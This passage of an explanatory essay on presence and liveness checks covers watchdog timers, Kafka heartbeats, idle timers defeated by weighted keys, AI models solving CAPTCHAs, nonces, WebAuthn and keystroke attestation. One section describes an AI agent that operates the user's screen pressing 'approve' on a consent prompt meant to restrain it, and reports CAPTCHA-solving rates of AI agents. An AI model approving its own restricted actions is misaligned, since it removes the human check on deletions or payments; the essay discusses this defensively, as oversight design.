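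The plaintiffs' software experts were Koopman and Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer whose team had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months. According to Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, a timer interrupt reset the watchdog. The slides also list what happened when each of the controller's 24 tasks died:

| Result of the task's death | Number of tasks |
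|---|---|
| The watchdog restarted the controller | 1 |
| The engine stalled for another reason | 4 |
| Another check acted, but only after a change at the accelerator or brake | 4 |
| Nothing detected the death in at least one vehicle test | 15 |

The evidence about the watchdog is fairly strong because it comes from vehicle tests by engineers from both sides as well as from the source code. But some of the 15 undetected task deaths were less dangerous than others. Eight of those tasks controlled the spark in a single cylinder, and a driver would presumably notice the engine running roughly if one of them died.

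The argument centred on a task that the court papers call Task X, which calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the failsafes. A separate task drove the throttle motor and would keep using the last value it received if Task X stopped. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 mph, Task X stopped, the car accelerated past 90 mph, and no failsafe acted for 30 seconds.

*A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) adds that the controller did check whether its processor was overloaded. But a dead task does no work, so when a task dies, the load falls and the processor looks healthier by that measure. Koopman had not seen the source code, so his account of the watchdog is not fully independent of Barr's.

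More broadly, he testified that he found it disturbing that the failsafes ran on the same processors as the calculations they checked (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Once a processor had made a mistake, he saw no reason to trust its check of its own work. A watchdog is useful here because its counter runs separately from the program, but resetting it unconditionally from an interrupt removes most of that advantage.

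Two years before the trial, NASA had studied the same model for NHTSA. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and, with the tools they used, found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. The complaints were not clear evidence of an electronic fault either. Owners reported about one case per 100,000 vehicles a year. Publicity brought a consistent rise in reports across Toyota's models, but the introduction of the electronic throttle did not.

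NASA also described a hypothetical failure in which the main processor opened the throttle and the monitoring system did not detect this. Barr's slides reproduce NASA's conditions for such a fault to escape detection, one of which is that the watchdog keeps receiving resets. Barr argued that Toyota's design met this condition because the interrupt would keep sending them.

The two investigations disagreed about some facts. NASA wrote that the software protected its throttle variables by storing several copies, but Barr found no second copy of the target throttle angle, the most important variable. NASA said it had unrestricted access to the design and source code. Koopman countered that NASA's team had worked with limited time and information and had not analysed the software in the separate monitor chip.

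Their main conclusions can still both be true. NASA was looking for a defect that would start the failure. Barr's table shows what the car does after a task has died, so it does not establish how often tasks die on the road. Koopman tried to fill this gap with general figures for computer chips, and estimated that random hardware faults would cause about 31 dangerous errors a year, per chip, across one model year of Camrys. The estimate is rough, and only a few of these errors would stop Task X, but it supports his view that a carmaker has to plan for dead tasks even if its programmers make no mistakes.

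The evidence about the crash itself is weaker. Barr could not say with certainty which defect was responsible, because the controller kept no log of such errors and restarting the car would have removed the traces. His explanation also required Task X to have died while Bookout's foot was already on the brake, and Bookout to have kept pumping the pedal without ever fully releasing it. If she had first pressed the brake after the task died, a check on the monitor chip should have detected the change and cut the power. Barr cited evidence that many drivers pump the brake this way, and 150 feet of skid marks suggested that she had braked hard.

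The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. As of 2014 the company still denied that its throttle system was flawed.

People on both sides claimed more than the evidence supported. After NASA's study, the US transportation secretary said there was "no electronic-based cause" for high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas, although NASA had said only that it did not find one. After the verdict, Barr said that his team had found the specific defects that NASA could not, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). His own slides were more cautious about the crash. There are good grounds for thinking that the watchdog was badly designed, but it is much less certain that the design caused a death.

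### Heartbeats from a healthy thread

A program can also supervise other programs, but Lazar warns that the supervisor can crash along with them, so it is no substitute for a hardware watchdog. In a system spread over several computers, the supervisor can run on a different machine from the programs it supervises. Each program then sends the supervisor a heartbeat, a regular message to show that the program is still running.

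Apache Kafka is a widely used system that stores streams of messages, such as a shop's orders, for other programs to process. These programs, called consumers, form a group and divide a stream between them. If a consumer's heartbeats stop for longer than a set limit, called the session timeout, a coordinator gives that consumer's share to the others.

In an early design, the consumer's main thread repeatedly fetched a batch of messages and processed them. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program.) The main thread sent heartbeats only as part of this cycle, so a consumer that got stuck stopped sending them, as it should.

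Under this design, the coordinator also removed working consumers if a batch took longer than the session timeout, which was 30 seconds by default. Another consumer then had to process the same messages again, and if the batch was always too slow, the group might never get past it. Users could lengthen the timeout to allow for slow batches, but a ten-minute timeout also meant waiting ten minutes to find out about a crash.

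Apache Kafka's *KIP-62*, a 2016 proposal that the project adopted, moved the heartbeats to a background thread. The consumer could then spend longer on a batch without missing heartbeats. But the background thread could also keep sending heartbeats after the main thread had got stuck, just as Koopman's interrupt keeps resetting the watchdog. The coordinator would treat the consumer as healthy and leave its share of the messages assigned to it, while the unprocessed ones piled up.

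The proposal therefore added a second limit, on the time between requests for more messages. If the main thread does not ask for another batch within this limit, the background thread stops the heartbeats and announces that the consumer is leaving the group. The consumer rejoins when it next asks for work. With the defaults in the proposal, 10 seconds for the session and 5 minutes between requests, the designs compare as follows:

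| Situation | Heartbeats from the main thread | Background heartbeats alone | Background heartbeats and a limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | Noticed within about 30 seconds | About 10 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| The main thread gets stuck | About 30 seconds | Never | About 5 minutes |
| A batch takes 2 minutes | Healthy consumer removed | No alarm | No alarm |

The final design detects crashes sooner and tolerates slow work, but it takes longer to notice a stuck thread. Kafka's developers accepted this because users usually worried more about crashes. The design relies on the consumer to monitor itself, since the background thread that enforces the limit runs inside the same program. However, if that thread dies, the heartbeats stop too, so its most likely failure causes a false absence rather than a false presence.

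The developers considered two simpler options. One was to let the background thread keep a consumer in the group indefinitely, which they rejected because they saw it as a step backwards. The other was a heartbeat command that users could call from their own code, which would have let careful programmers define what counted as progress. But the developers expected most users to call it in a loop from a separate thread, recreating the original mistake in thousands of programs.

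*KIP-848*, by Jacot, Wang and Gustafson, describes a newer protocol for Kafka's consumer groups, which became generally available in Kafka 4.0. Consumers can set their own heartbeat interval only under the older "classic" protocol, according to Conduktor's guide to Kafka settings, *heartbeat.interval.ms*. Under the classic protocol, the interval should typically be no more than a third of the session timeout, so that one lost heartbeat does not look like a crash.

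Even the limit on requests shows only that the consumer keeps asking for messages. A consumer that discarded every message because of a bug would still request new batches very promptly. To catch that, somebody has to check the results, for example by comparing the number of orders received with the number shipped.

### When the monitor and the users disagree

In 2017 Huang and colleagues described a general form of this problem, which they called gray failure, in large cloud systems. The system's failure detector reports a component as healthy while the programs or people that depend on it see it failing. A total crash is easier to deal with because the detector also reports the failure, so the system can switch to a spare.

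A server can keep answering a small test message every second after losing its connection to the disk that holds its customers' files. The test needs only the network and a little processor time, so it succeeds even though customers' requests fail without the disk. Sending the test ten times as often would not reveal the fault, because the test never uses the disk. The detector would have to read a file from it, as customers' requests do.

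The stuck Kafka consumer is a gray failure if nothing limits the time between its requests. Its heartbeats arrive on time, but anyone waiting for an order sees no progress. The backlog of unprocessed messages is a better indicator because it depends on the work getting done, but a sudden rush of orders can also create a backlog while every consumer is working at full capacity. An operator would want to know both how much is waiting and whether the consumer is completing anything.

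### Signals that come from the work

The task flags, Kafka's request limit and the test that reads a file all get their signal from the work that needs to continue. The same approach suits human operators. On a train, throttle and brake movements that fit the track are better evidence that the operator is alert than presses of a reset button, unless software such as Trip Optimizer is making those movements.

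Once software has taken over that work, a presence check needs to detect whatever the operator still does. This is difficult on a ship, where an officer may keep a perfect lookout in open water for an hour and leave no trace of it. The check would require a small added task that depends on looking out, such as recording the ships in sight, and officers might reasonably resent the extra work.

A hung task completes no more work and sets no more flags, but a drowsy person may carry out some duties and miss others. The engineer in Manitoba, for example, dimmed his headlight on time but did not answer his conductor. A check that accepted either act would have counted him as present. A check that required both, as task flags do, would have detected the missing answer, but it would also have raised false alarms over the calls he had missed earlier in the trip.

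## Clicks, keystrokes and account activity produced by software

Computers also check whether their users are present. After a few minutes without input, an office laptop locks its screen so that nobody else can use it while its owner is away, and a chat program changes the owner's status from available to away. Both rely on an idle timer, which measures the time since the last key press or mouse movement.

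### From a key press to a green light

On Windows, a program can call the function GetLastInputInfo to get the time of the last input event. Microsoft describes the function as useful for detecting idle users. The program subtracts that time from the current time to find how long ago the last input occurred, as in the code of Chromium (2011), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The function reports only a time, not which key was pressed or what pressed it.

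In Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program, a coloured symbol shows colleagues whether somebody is available. According to Microsoft's *User presence in Teams*, the status on a computer changes to Away after a few minutes of inactivity or when the screen locks. Companies can use the status to route incoming calls, so if it wrongly shows someone as available, a customer's call may go to someone who is away.

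Teams users can choose a status less available than the one the program has calculated, but not a more available one. Somebody who has left the room therefore can't keep a green status by picking "Available" from the menu, but a key press every minute or two will keep it green.

Presence indicators have come to accept more signals because they sometimes showed active people as away. This could happen to people who used Teams in a web browser while they were busy in another program. Topedia's *Teams on the web can now detect device activity* describes an option, due to reach users by December 2025, that lets Teams detect activity on the whole device through the browser. This helps people who are working in other programs, but stray input anywhere on the computer can also keep a user marked as available.

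A program can also look for input in the wrong place. Raymond Chen's *Why doesn't GetLastInputInfo() return info for the user I'm impersonating?* (2026) describes a customer whose background service tried to check when each signed-in user had last been active. The result always showed no activity since the computer started. GetLastInputInfo covers only the session that calls it, and background services run in a separate session that receives no keyboard input. The service needs a helper program in each user's session to get the correct time.

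### Where an event loses its origin

A key press travels from the keyboard to its driver, then to Windows, and then to the program in use. Other software can add input near the start of this route. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* documents a command that inserts artificial keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks into the input stream. Accessibility programs use it to press keys for people who can't easily press them. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010) calls the command a backdoor into the mechanism that keyboard and mouse drivers use to report input.

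The idle timer also counts these artificial events as input. Microsoft warns that the time of the last input can jump backwards, because an event from SendInput supplies its own timestamp. The timer has the same weakness as the alerter at Hoxie, which sensed the horn circuit after the point where the automatic sequencer joined it.

On Linux, a program can create a virtual keyboard or mouse. The Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module* includes an example that creates a device labelled as a USB keyboard from a made-up vendor and simulates pressing the space bar. Another example moves the mouse pointer diagonally in 50 small steps. The operating system delivers these events to other programs the same way it delivers events from a real device.

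Windows gives programs that inspect keyboard events at a low level a flag showing whether software injected each one, according to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*. An idle timer could use this flag to ignore injected keystrokes, but it would then lock out people who type through accessibility software. It would also still count input from a weight resting on a real key, or from a gadget that plugs in as a mouse, because those events arrive through an ordinary driver.

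### Employees who weighed down a key

In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth and investment business. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) reports that the bank told FINRA, the regulator of US brokers, that it had dismissed them after reviewing allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". That wording doesn't establish how the employees did it, for how long, or whether they left any work undone.

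A British police disciplinary case involved a Durham detective who held down keys on 38 occasions over 12 days in the winter of 2024–25. HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025) quotes the ruling's account of one morning, when the only input for 88 minutes was about 30 presses of "h" and then more than 16,000 of "i", or about three a second. A keyboard repeats a letter for as long as its key stays down, so an object resting on a key can produce thousands of events.

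The ruling said that the detective had spent 45 of 85 logged-in hours pretending to work. The laptop data can establish that a single key was the only input for long periods, which is very strong evidence that nobody was typing normally. That he was not working at all is an inference, since a keyboard log doesn't cover reading on paper or talking on the phone. The inference was reasonable here because he had resigned and offered no defence, but other officers who did much the same thing turned out to be doing quite different things at the time:

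| Officer | Object on the keys | What the officer was reportedly doing |
|---|---|---|
| Detective constable, Norfolk | Nail varnish bottle | Revising for an exam and doing other work |
| Detective constable, Avon and Somerset | Mobile phone | Brief household chores, by her account |
| Sergeant, Avon and Somerset | Corner of a picture frame | Watching for calls on another screen, by her account |
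| Officer, Leicestershire | Watch | Sleeping, with the sound up in case of calls |

The Norfolk officer, whose case appears in HR Grapevine's *'Stupid thing'* (2026), was awake and did some work while the bottle pressed her keys. HR Magazine's *Police officer found guilty of work avoidance tactics* reports that the Leicestershire officer was asleep for most of the working day on more than 30 occasions. The data for a held key looks the same in both cases. The Norfolk hearing found misconduct, and the Leicestershire hearing found gross misconduct.

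The two Avon and Somerset officers said they had wanted to keep the laptop awake. Wellington Today reports that the chief constable rejected the detective's explanation because the conduct, which lasted from March 2023 to August 2024, was "persistent and prolonged". The duration counts against her claim that she did only brief chores, but less against the rest of her explanation, since a person might want to keep a laptop awake every day.

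Avon and Somerset Police's *Detective dismissed without notice after gross misconduct outcome* (2025) reports that the detective opened documents before holding down the keys. This is better evidence of deception, because keeping a screen awake doesn't require an open document. It is not conclusive, since she could also have opened a blank document so that thousands of stray letters would do no harm.

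An Avon and Somerset Police sergeant weighed down her keyboard on most of her shifts in April and May 2024. The force's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026) acknowledges that she had some mitigating circumstances, but the panel found gross misconduct and the force dismissed her.

Investigators noticed these officers because they produced too many keystrokes. The sergeant's keystrokes were three to eight times those of colleagues in similar roles, and use of one key on the Leicestershire laptop was 83 times the average. A manager who measured effort by keystrokes would have ranked both officers among the hardest workers. A device that pressed one key every few minutes would keep a laptop awake without noticeably raising the keystroke total, so the known cases give little idea of how common the practice is.

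The officers wanted to keep their laptops awake, which is also a familiar response to being wrongly treated as absent. An idle timer can't distinguish an officer who has gone home from one who is reading at the desk. But a weight that keeps the laptop from locking while an officer reads also keeps it from locking after the officer leaves, and anybody who walks past can then use it.

### Tests meant to tell people from programs

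Websites have long used a stricter check, the CAPTCHA, which asks a visitor to solve a puzzle. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". When computer scientists formally described the idea in 2003, they relied on problems that people found easy and programs could not yet solve, such as reading distorted text. They argued that a puzzle no program could solve would keep bots out, and that a program that could solve it would be an advance in artificial intelligence. They also noted that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that had been stated precisely.

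Reading distorted text is now easy for AI. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, and four of the models transcribed every text puzzle correctly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 90% of the time across all ten kinds on uncluttered pages.

Other puzzles remain harder for AI than for people. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 puzzles of 20 kinds. People solved 94.1%, while three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model solved only 11.4% at first, mostly because it did not press the submit button. It reached 71.7% after training first on examples and then by trial and error.

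*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) found much larger gaps using puzzles designed to defeat AI agents. People solved 98.8% of them, while the agents mostly failed. The agents often looked at the right part of the page but chose the wrong action, such as clicking "submit" when they should have dragged something. They all used Browser-Use, a framework that Zhang and colleagues criticise because it can't perform some fine movements. The result may partly reflect limits in how the framework controls the mouse. Developers have also released stronger models since all of these tests.

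Allowing several attempts closes much of the remaining gap. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that a model able to solve about 60% of puzzles on the first try will pass within three tries more than 90% of the time. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) found a similar effect on Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service. Their free software, running on an ordinary laptop, solved only 58% of one kind of image challenge and 43.5% of another, but it passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions.

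The figures from Zhang and colleagues give a rough likelihood ratio for a person versus a program. If a person passes 94.1% of the time and the best commercial model 69.2%, a pass has a ratio of about 1.4, which is barely evidence of a person. A failure has a ratio of 0.19, which is stronger evidence of a program. If the site allows three independent attempts, a person almost always passes at least once and the model does so 97% of the time, so the ratio for a pass falls to about 1.03.

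A site can try to recover some of the difference by checking how the visitor reached the answer. In one part of their study, Song and colleagues accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags also fitted the task. On the eight kinds of puzzle with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 45%. But software produces the movements as well as the answer, and nobody had trained these models to pass such a check. The small model that learned to press "submit" suggests that training can close this kind of gap quickly.

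### What websites check instead

Many sites now try to avoid puzzles. One version of reCAPTCHA monitors a visitor's behaviour in the background and gives the site a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human). Google also considers the visitor's past browsing and the age of their Google account. A visitor with a good reputation may never see a puzzle, while one with a doubtful score gets an image challenge. Sivakorn and Gottlieb argue that this fallback has become the weakest part of the system.

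In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents the product as a way to assess people, bots and AI agents together. Sites can set rules based on risk scores, the type of automation and the identity of an agent. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can show a QR code and require a human to respond. Zhen calls this challenge resistant to AI and says it should make automated fraud uneconomic. The announcement gives no measured failure rate for people or programs.

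Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has also moved away from testing visitors only once, when they arrive. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports that automated programs make about 57% of web requests by Cloudflare's count, and that a new Cloudflare tool follows a visitor's whole session. This covers cases that a CAPTCHA misses, where a person solves the puzzle and a program then takes over.

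Many of those programs are welcome, however. A shop may be glad to sell to an AI assistant that is spending a customer's money. Cloudflare now says that telling bots from humans matters less and less, according to PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*. That view is sensible for a company trying to stop abuse, since harmful visitors are unwelcome whether or not they are human, but it doesn't help a site that needs to know whether a particular customer is at the screen.

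### AI agents that act as their users

Reputation belongs to an account or browser, so a program using either one inherits it. For this reason, Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested with fresh, signed-out browsers. A bot in a browser signed in to a trusted Google account might have passed without solving anything.

An AI agent can carry out a task on websites for its user. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested receive a picture of the screen and reply with an action, such as clicking a certain point, typing text or dragging. If the agent works in a browser where its user has signed in, the website receives these actions as part of the user's session. Any message the agent sends carries the user's name, and any order it places appears in the user's purchase history.

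An agent that controls the user's desktop through artificial input also resets the idle timer, so the screen stays unlocked and the status light stays green while the user is at lunch. Unlike the officer with the picture frame, the user has done nothing to deceive anyone. The agent's typing and clicking may also be varied and plausible, so counting repeated keys would not reveal it.

Other agents run in rented browsers on remote computers. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the best deal on a flight to New York. The user's keyboard stays idle, but if the agent signs in to the airline's site as the user, the user still appears active to the airline.

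Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to $400 on a flight and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. the agent finds a ticket for $380, ticks a box confirming that the user has read the conditions, and pays. The airline's record shows that the user accepted the conditions at 3 a.m. The user authorised the purchase, but was asleep then and has never seen the conditions.

An approval record of this kind shows that somebody or something operated a control in the customer's session. Whether the customer agreed to the purchase depends on their earlier instruction, which the airline doesn't have. That instruction may matter most in a payment dispute. But if the box was meant to make a person stop and read, the record is no evidence that anyone did.

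The problem is more serious when the approval is supposed to restrain the agent itself. A developer might require a person's consent before an agent deletes files or sends money, but if the consent button appears on a screen the agent can operate, the agent can press it. An agent that has learned to close pop-up windows to finish its task may press "approve" for the same reason, without intending to escape supervision. Similarly, a routine interrupt can reset a watchdog timer after the main program has failed.

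The approval therefore has to come through something the agent cannot operate. Windows offers a partial barrier. It stops programs from sending artificial input to programs with higher privileges, so an agent with ordinary privileges could not click a button in a higher-privilege approval window. A page in the user's browser has no such protection from an agent that controls the browser. A prompt on a separate phone is safer if the agent cannot access the phone, and a security key can require a physical touch.

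Even when the right person clicks, they may not have paid attention to the request. The train driver at Port Hedland answered four alerts in a row and remembered none of them, and a user who sees 50 approval requests a day could easily fall into a similar habit. The record would be more informative if it included the text on the screen, the device that sent the approval and the time between the request and the click. Approval of a three-page request after one second is good evidence that nobody read it, but a longer delay is weaker evidence that somebody did, because the user may have been doing something else.

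Some agents now identify themselves using Web Bot Auth, a method Cloudflare supports. The agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets the website check who operates it. Google's new product uses the same method and is meant to link an agent's identity to its user's. The airline in the example could then accurately record that an agent had accepted the conditions on the customer's behalf.

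A valid signature is strong evidence that a particular agent sent the request. A missing signature is weak evidence that the customer is clicking, because some agents don't sign their requests. It will become stronger evidence if nearly all legitimate agents adopt the method, though people running fraudulent agents will still have good reason to leave the signature out.

### Accounts that stay active without their owners

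Some presence checks have waiting periods of several months, which gives automation far more time to interfere. As of August 2026, Google's Inactive Account Manager still counted check-ins from Android devices as a sign that the owner was active.

Android devices contact Google automatically. Google's *Learn about the Android Device Configuration Service* explains that they usually do so every few days and send identifiers for both the device and the account. Google doesn't say whether these are the check-ins that Inactive Account Manager counts as activity. If they are, a tablet left plugged in after its owner's death could delay the notification to the owner's contacts for as long as it has power and an internet connection. A phone would usually cause a shorter delay, because its battery would run out within days.

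Google is clearer about its separate policy of deleting accounts after two years without use. It says activity depends on the account, not the device, which suggests that an idle tablet would not count as activity. Inactive Account Manager has its own list of signals, so an idle tablet might still count there. Leaving a signed-in tablet untouched on a charger until after the deadline would test this.

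The deletion policy also treats some accounts as active even when nobody uses them. An account qualifies if it has a current subscription or a gift card balance, manages a child's account, or has ever bought a digital book or film. A single purchase therefore keeps an account active permanently, so its status doesn't indicate whether the owner is alive.

This is probably the right choice for deletion, because deleting a living customer's photographs and purchases is much worse than storing a dead customer's for a few more years. The balance is different for a service that passes on data after its owner dies. Such a service keeps the family waiting if it treats a dead owner as alive, but it may send private email to the intended recipient too early if it wrongly concludes that the owner has died.

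A check-in app for people who live alone can avoid relying on background traffic by asking for a deliberate act, such as pressing a button once a day, and messaging a relative if no press arrives. If the app waits 24 hours and then allows another 12 for a late reply, someone who collapsed just after pressing the button could lie there for 36 hours before the relative heard anything. A shorter limit would reduce that delay but cause more false alarms when users overslept or left the phone in another room.

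The designer might reduce those alarms by counting other signs of life, such as unlocking the phone or walking with it, which are both reasonable evidence that somebody is using the phone. Counting the phone's contact with the network would be a mistake, since that happens automatically. An AI agent that answered the daily prompt along with the user's other messages would make the app useless.

Automatic payments have the same weakness, although few people think of them as a presence check. A landlord whose tenant pays on time has no reason to check on them. But if the tenant's bank sends the rent each month by standing order, its arrival shows that the account had enough money, not that the tenant is alive. A pension may also arrive in the account automatically, so the payments could continue long after the tenant's death. A water meter would be better evidence because someone usually has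 to turn on a tap, although a dripping tap would also keep the meter moving.

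## Ways to tie a signal to a person who is there

To be better evidence of a person than an automatic payment, a signal needs both origin and freshness. It has origin if it came from the claimed source, and freshness if that source has just made it, rather than it being a recording or a replay. Many signals have only one of these properties.

Suppose a woman phones her bank and reads out today's headline to prove that the call is live. The bank can rule out a recording from last week, because nobody knew the headline then. But anyone can read a headline aloud, including a program that imitates her voice, so the headline doesn't show who is speaking. A signed but undated letter has the opposite problem, because the signature may show who wrote it but not when.

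### Challenge and response

A headline is a fairly poor test of freshness, because it stays current all day and a well-informed impostor might predict it. Computers instead use a nonce, a number used only once. The checker picks a large random number and sends it as a challenge. The other side signs it with a private key, a secret number stored on its device, and returns the signature. The checker can then use the matching public key to confirm that this private key signed this nonce. If the checker sends the challenge at 10:00:00 and receives the reply at 10:00:04, somebody or something used the key within those four seconds, because nobody could have signed the number before it existed.

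A response computed from a fresh nonce and a secret key shows that it is recent and that it came from a holder of the key. A train alerter's flashing light is also a challenge, but the correct response is always the same button press, so a device that presses the button every minute can answer without detecting the light.

Even a fresh answer from the right person may belong to a different conversation. *Casper* (Lowe, Broadfoot and colleagues, 2009), a manual for software that searches protocols for attacks, describes an exchange that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. Alice sends Bob a nonce and her name, encrypted so only Bob can read them. Bob returns her nonce with one of his own, encrypted so only Alice can read them. Alice then sends Bob's nonce back, encrypted for him. Each has apparently proved their identity by reading a message only they could read.

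In 1995 Gavin Lowe found a flaw in the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. If Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest third party, Mallory, he can pass her nonce on to Bob under her name. Mallory cannot read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice as if it were his own. She decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce to Mallory, who passes it to Bob, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice. Lowe fixed this by putting Bob's name in Bob's reply. Alice would then see Bob's name in a message that supposedly came from Mallory, and stop.

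In this attack, Alice answered Bob's fresh challenge with her own key, but she thought she was answering Mallory. Bob can conclude from her relayed answer that she was there, but not that she consented to a payment.

### Lowe's levels of authentication

Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, sorted the guarantees that such exchanges can give into levels. Suppose a control room checks on a night guard whose handset signs each reply. The main levels, from weakest to strongest, would mean the following:

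| Level | What the control room knows after a completed check |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | The guard's handset has taken part in some check, with anyone, at some time |
| Weak agreement | The handset has taken part in a check with this control room |
| Non-injective agreement | The handset was also the side that replied, and both sides used the same data, such as the number of the gate |
| Injective agreement | Each completed check also has its own separate reply, so one reply cannot count twice |

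Aliveness is a surprisingly weak property. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a survey of software for verifying protocols, gives it as a formula:

end(A, B, i) ⇒ there is a time j with start(B, j)

The formula requires that if A completes a run at time i, apparently with B, then B took part in a run at some time j. It doesn't limit the gap between i and j or require B's run to have been with A, so a guard whose handset replied to somebody last year would satisfy it.

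None of the four levels requires the reply to be recent. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018) lists "recent aliveness" as a separate property in Lowe's scheme. Lowe suggested that unique, unpredictable nonces could ensure both recency and a separate reply for every check. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson proved this formally in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*.

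Wilson and colleagues also added levels for exchanges in which only one side proves its identity. When someone opens a secure web page, the browser usually verifies the website, but the website doesn't already know the visitor. Many presence checks are also one-way, because the control room needs to recognise the guard but the guard may not need to recognise the control room. However, someone who doesn't know who is asking may answer a relayed challenge, as Alice did.

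All these properties concern the holder of the key, which in practice is a device. A handset that replies automatically to every challenge can satisfy even injective agreement every night after the guard has gone home. Cryptography can establish which device replied and when, but linking that device to a person requires something else.

### What a touch on a security key shows

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, and many have a touch sensor to check that a person is there. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) is the latest version of WebAuthn, the standard that lets people log in to websites with security keys or with the passkeys on their phones and laptops.

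The website sends a random challenge, which is 32 bytes long in W3C's sample code. The browser adds the site's address and sends the security key a short fingerprint of this data, called a digest. The key waits for the user to respond, then signs the digest together with at least 37 bytes of its own data. Of these, 32 identify the site, 4 hold a counter that helps detect copied keys, and 1 holds yes-or-no flags.

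The "user presence" flag records a simple interaction with the key, typically a touch. The "user verification" flag requires something that helps distinguish users, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. Even then, the site doesn't learn who the user is, only that the same user has taken part each time. W3C counts several people who share a key as one user, so the site can't distinguish between two partners who both know the PIN.

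Malware on the computer can request a signature from a security key, but it cannot supply the touch. The touch sensor connects to the key's own chip, which sets and signs the flag that records the touch. The computer has no command for simulating a touch, and if malware changed the flag afterwards, the signature would no longer match. An idle timer has no such protection against artificial keystrokes.

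A touch on a security key shows only that something touched it after a request arrived. A small motor with a conductive tip could press the key all day with no one present. Malware could also wait until the user was about to log in, send its own request first and let the user's touch approve that instead. Most security keys have no screen to show users which request they are approving. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and a touch is weak evidence of either.

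The flag is only as reliable as the device that sets it. The standard allows software to do the job of a security key, and W3C warns that data from such software may be no more trustworthy than the browser's when the software is part of the browser. The website receives the same format in both cases, but to tell them apart it can request an attestation, signed evidence of the device's make and properties, when the user registers. Some passkeys can also exist on several devices, so a signature doesn't always show which one the user was holding.

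Websites also have to request the right check and read the result. By default, a site asks for user verification but doesn't require it, so a login can succeed without it. Browsers can also create a passkey in the background, without a touch or a PIN, if the user has already agreed to this, so a new passkey is not always evidence of a person at the keyboard.

The touch also shows only that someone was there at login. The session may stay open for hours afterward, and an AI agent in the same browser can act throughout that time without another touch. A site can fix this by requesting a new signature for each important action, but the user then has to touch the key more often.

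### Keystrokes that malware could not fake

People would soon tire of touching a key for every email. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) instead proposed using ordinary typing and clicking as evidence that a person was there. It targeted botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent most of the world's spam.

In one design, a small program called the attester ran beneath the computer's operating system, where malware could not alter it. The attester read the keyboard and mouse directly, so keystrokes that other software injected higher up would not count. A security chip checked the attester's code at startup and released the attester's signing key only if the code was unchanged.

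To send a message, the email program gave the attester a digest of the text. For the strictest type of request, the attester signed only if it had detected a key press or mouse click within the past second. It included a nonce so the receiving server could reject a signature it had already seen. Changing the message would invalidate the signature because the digest would no longer match.

The researchers tested the idea on a month of recorded activity from 328 computer users at Intel, combined with recordings of spam and other bot traffic. They assumed the bots would adapt to the system as well as they could. They estimated that 92% less spam would get past a filter, with no legitimate email lost. The system also identified more than 87% of fraudulent ad clicks without rejecting any human clicks.

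The remaining attacks succeeded because a bot could "harvest" real keystrokes: while the user typed a letter, the bot could request a signature for its own message within a second of any key press. The attester limited this by leaving at least a second between signatures. Ten minutes of steady typing could still give a bot up to 600 signed messages, but bots at the time sent tens of thousands within a few hours.

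This limit works against spammers because they depend on volume. It would do little to protect a bank transfer, where an attacker needs only one signature.

Gummadi and colleagues considered two ways to tie the signature more closely to what the user wanted. The attester could have taken over the screen and asked the user to approve each message, but they expected people to click "OK" out of habit. It could also have compared each message with the user's recent typing, which a bot's message would have matched poorly. They judged this too complicated because people so often switch windows, delete and paste. The comparison would work even less well now that many people send text drafted by AI.

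The design also assumed that users would not tamper with their own hardware. A picture frame resting on a real key would probably have produced repeated signatures.

### A signature that needs a hand on the phone

Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, replace the keystroke with the tiny involuntary movements of a person's hand. The authors work for Aerendir Mobile, a Californian company. Their system signs a file on a phone only after the motion sensors detect a living user:

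1. The app computes a digest of the file.
2. The sensors record movement for one second, and software classifies it as human or not.
3. If it appears human, the phone's secure chip signs the digest, an identifier for the app and a counter that rises with every signature.
4. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the digest, check the signature and ask the company's server whether the key is still valid.

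The server keeps its list of keys in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. It periodically publishes a summary of the log on a public ledger, so outsiders can check whether the server has given different people different answers about the same key.

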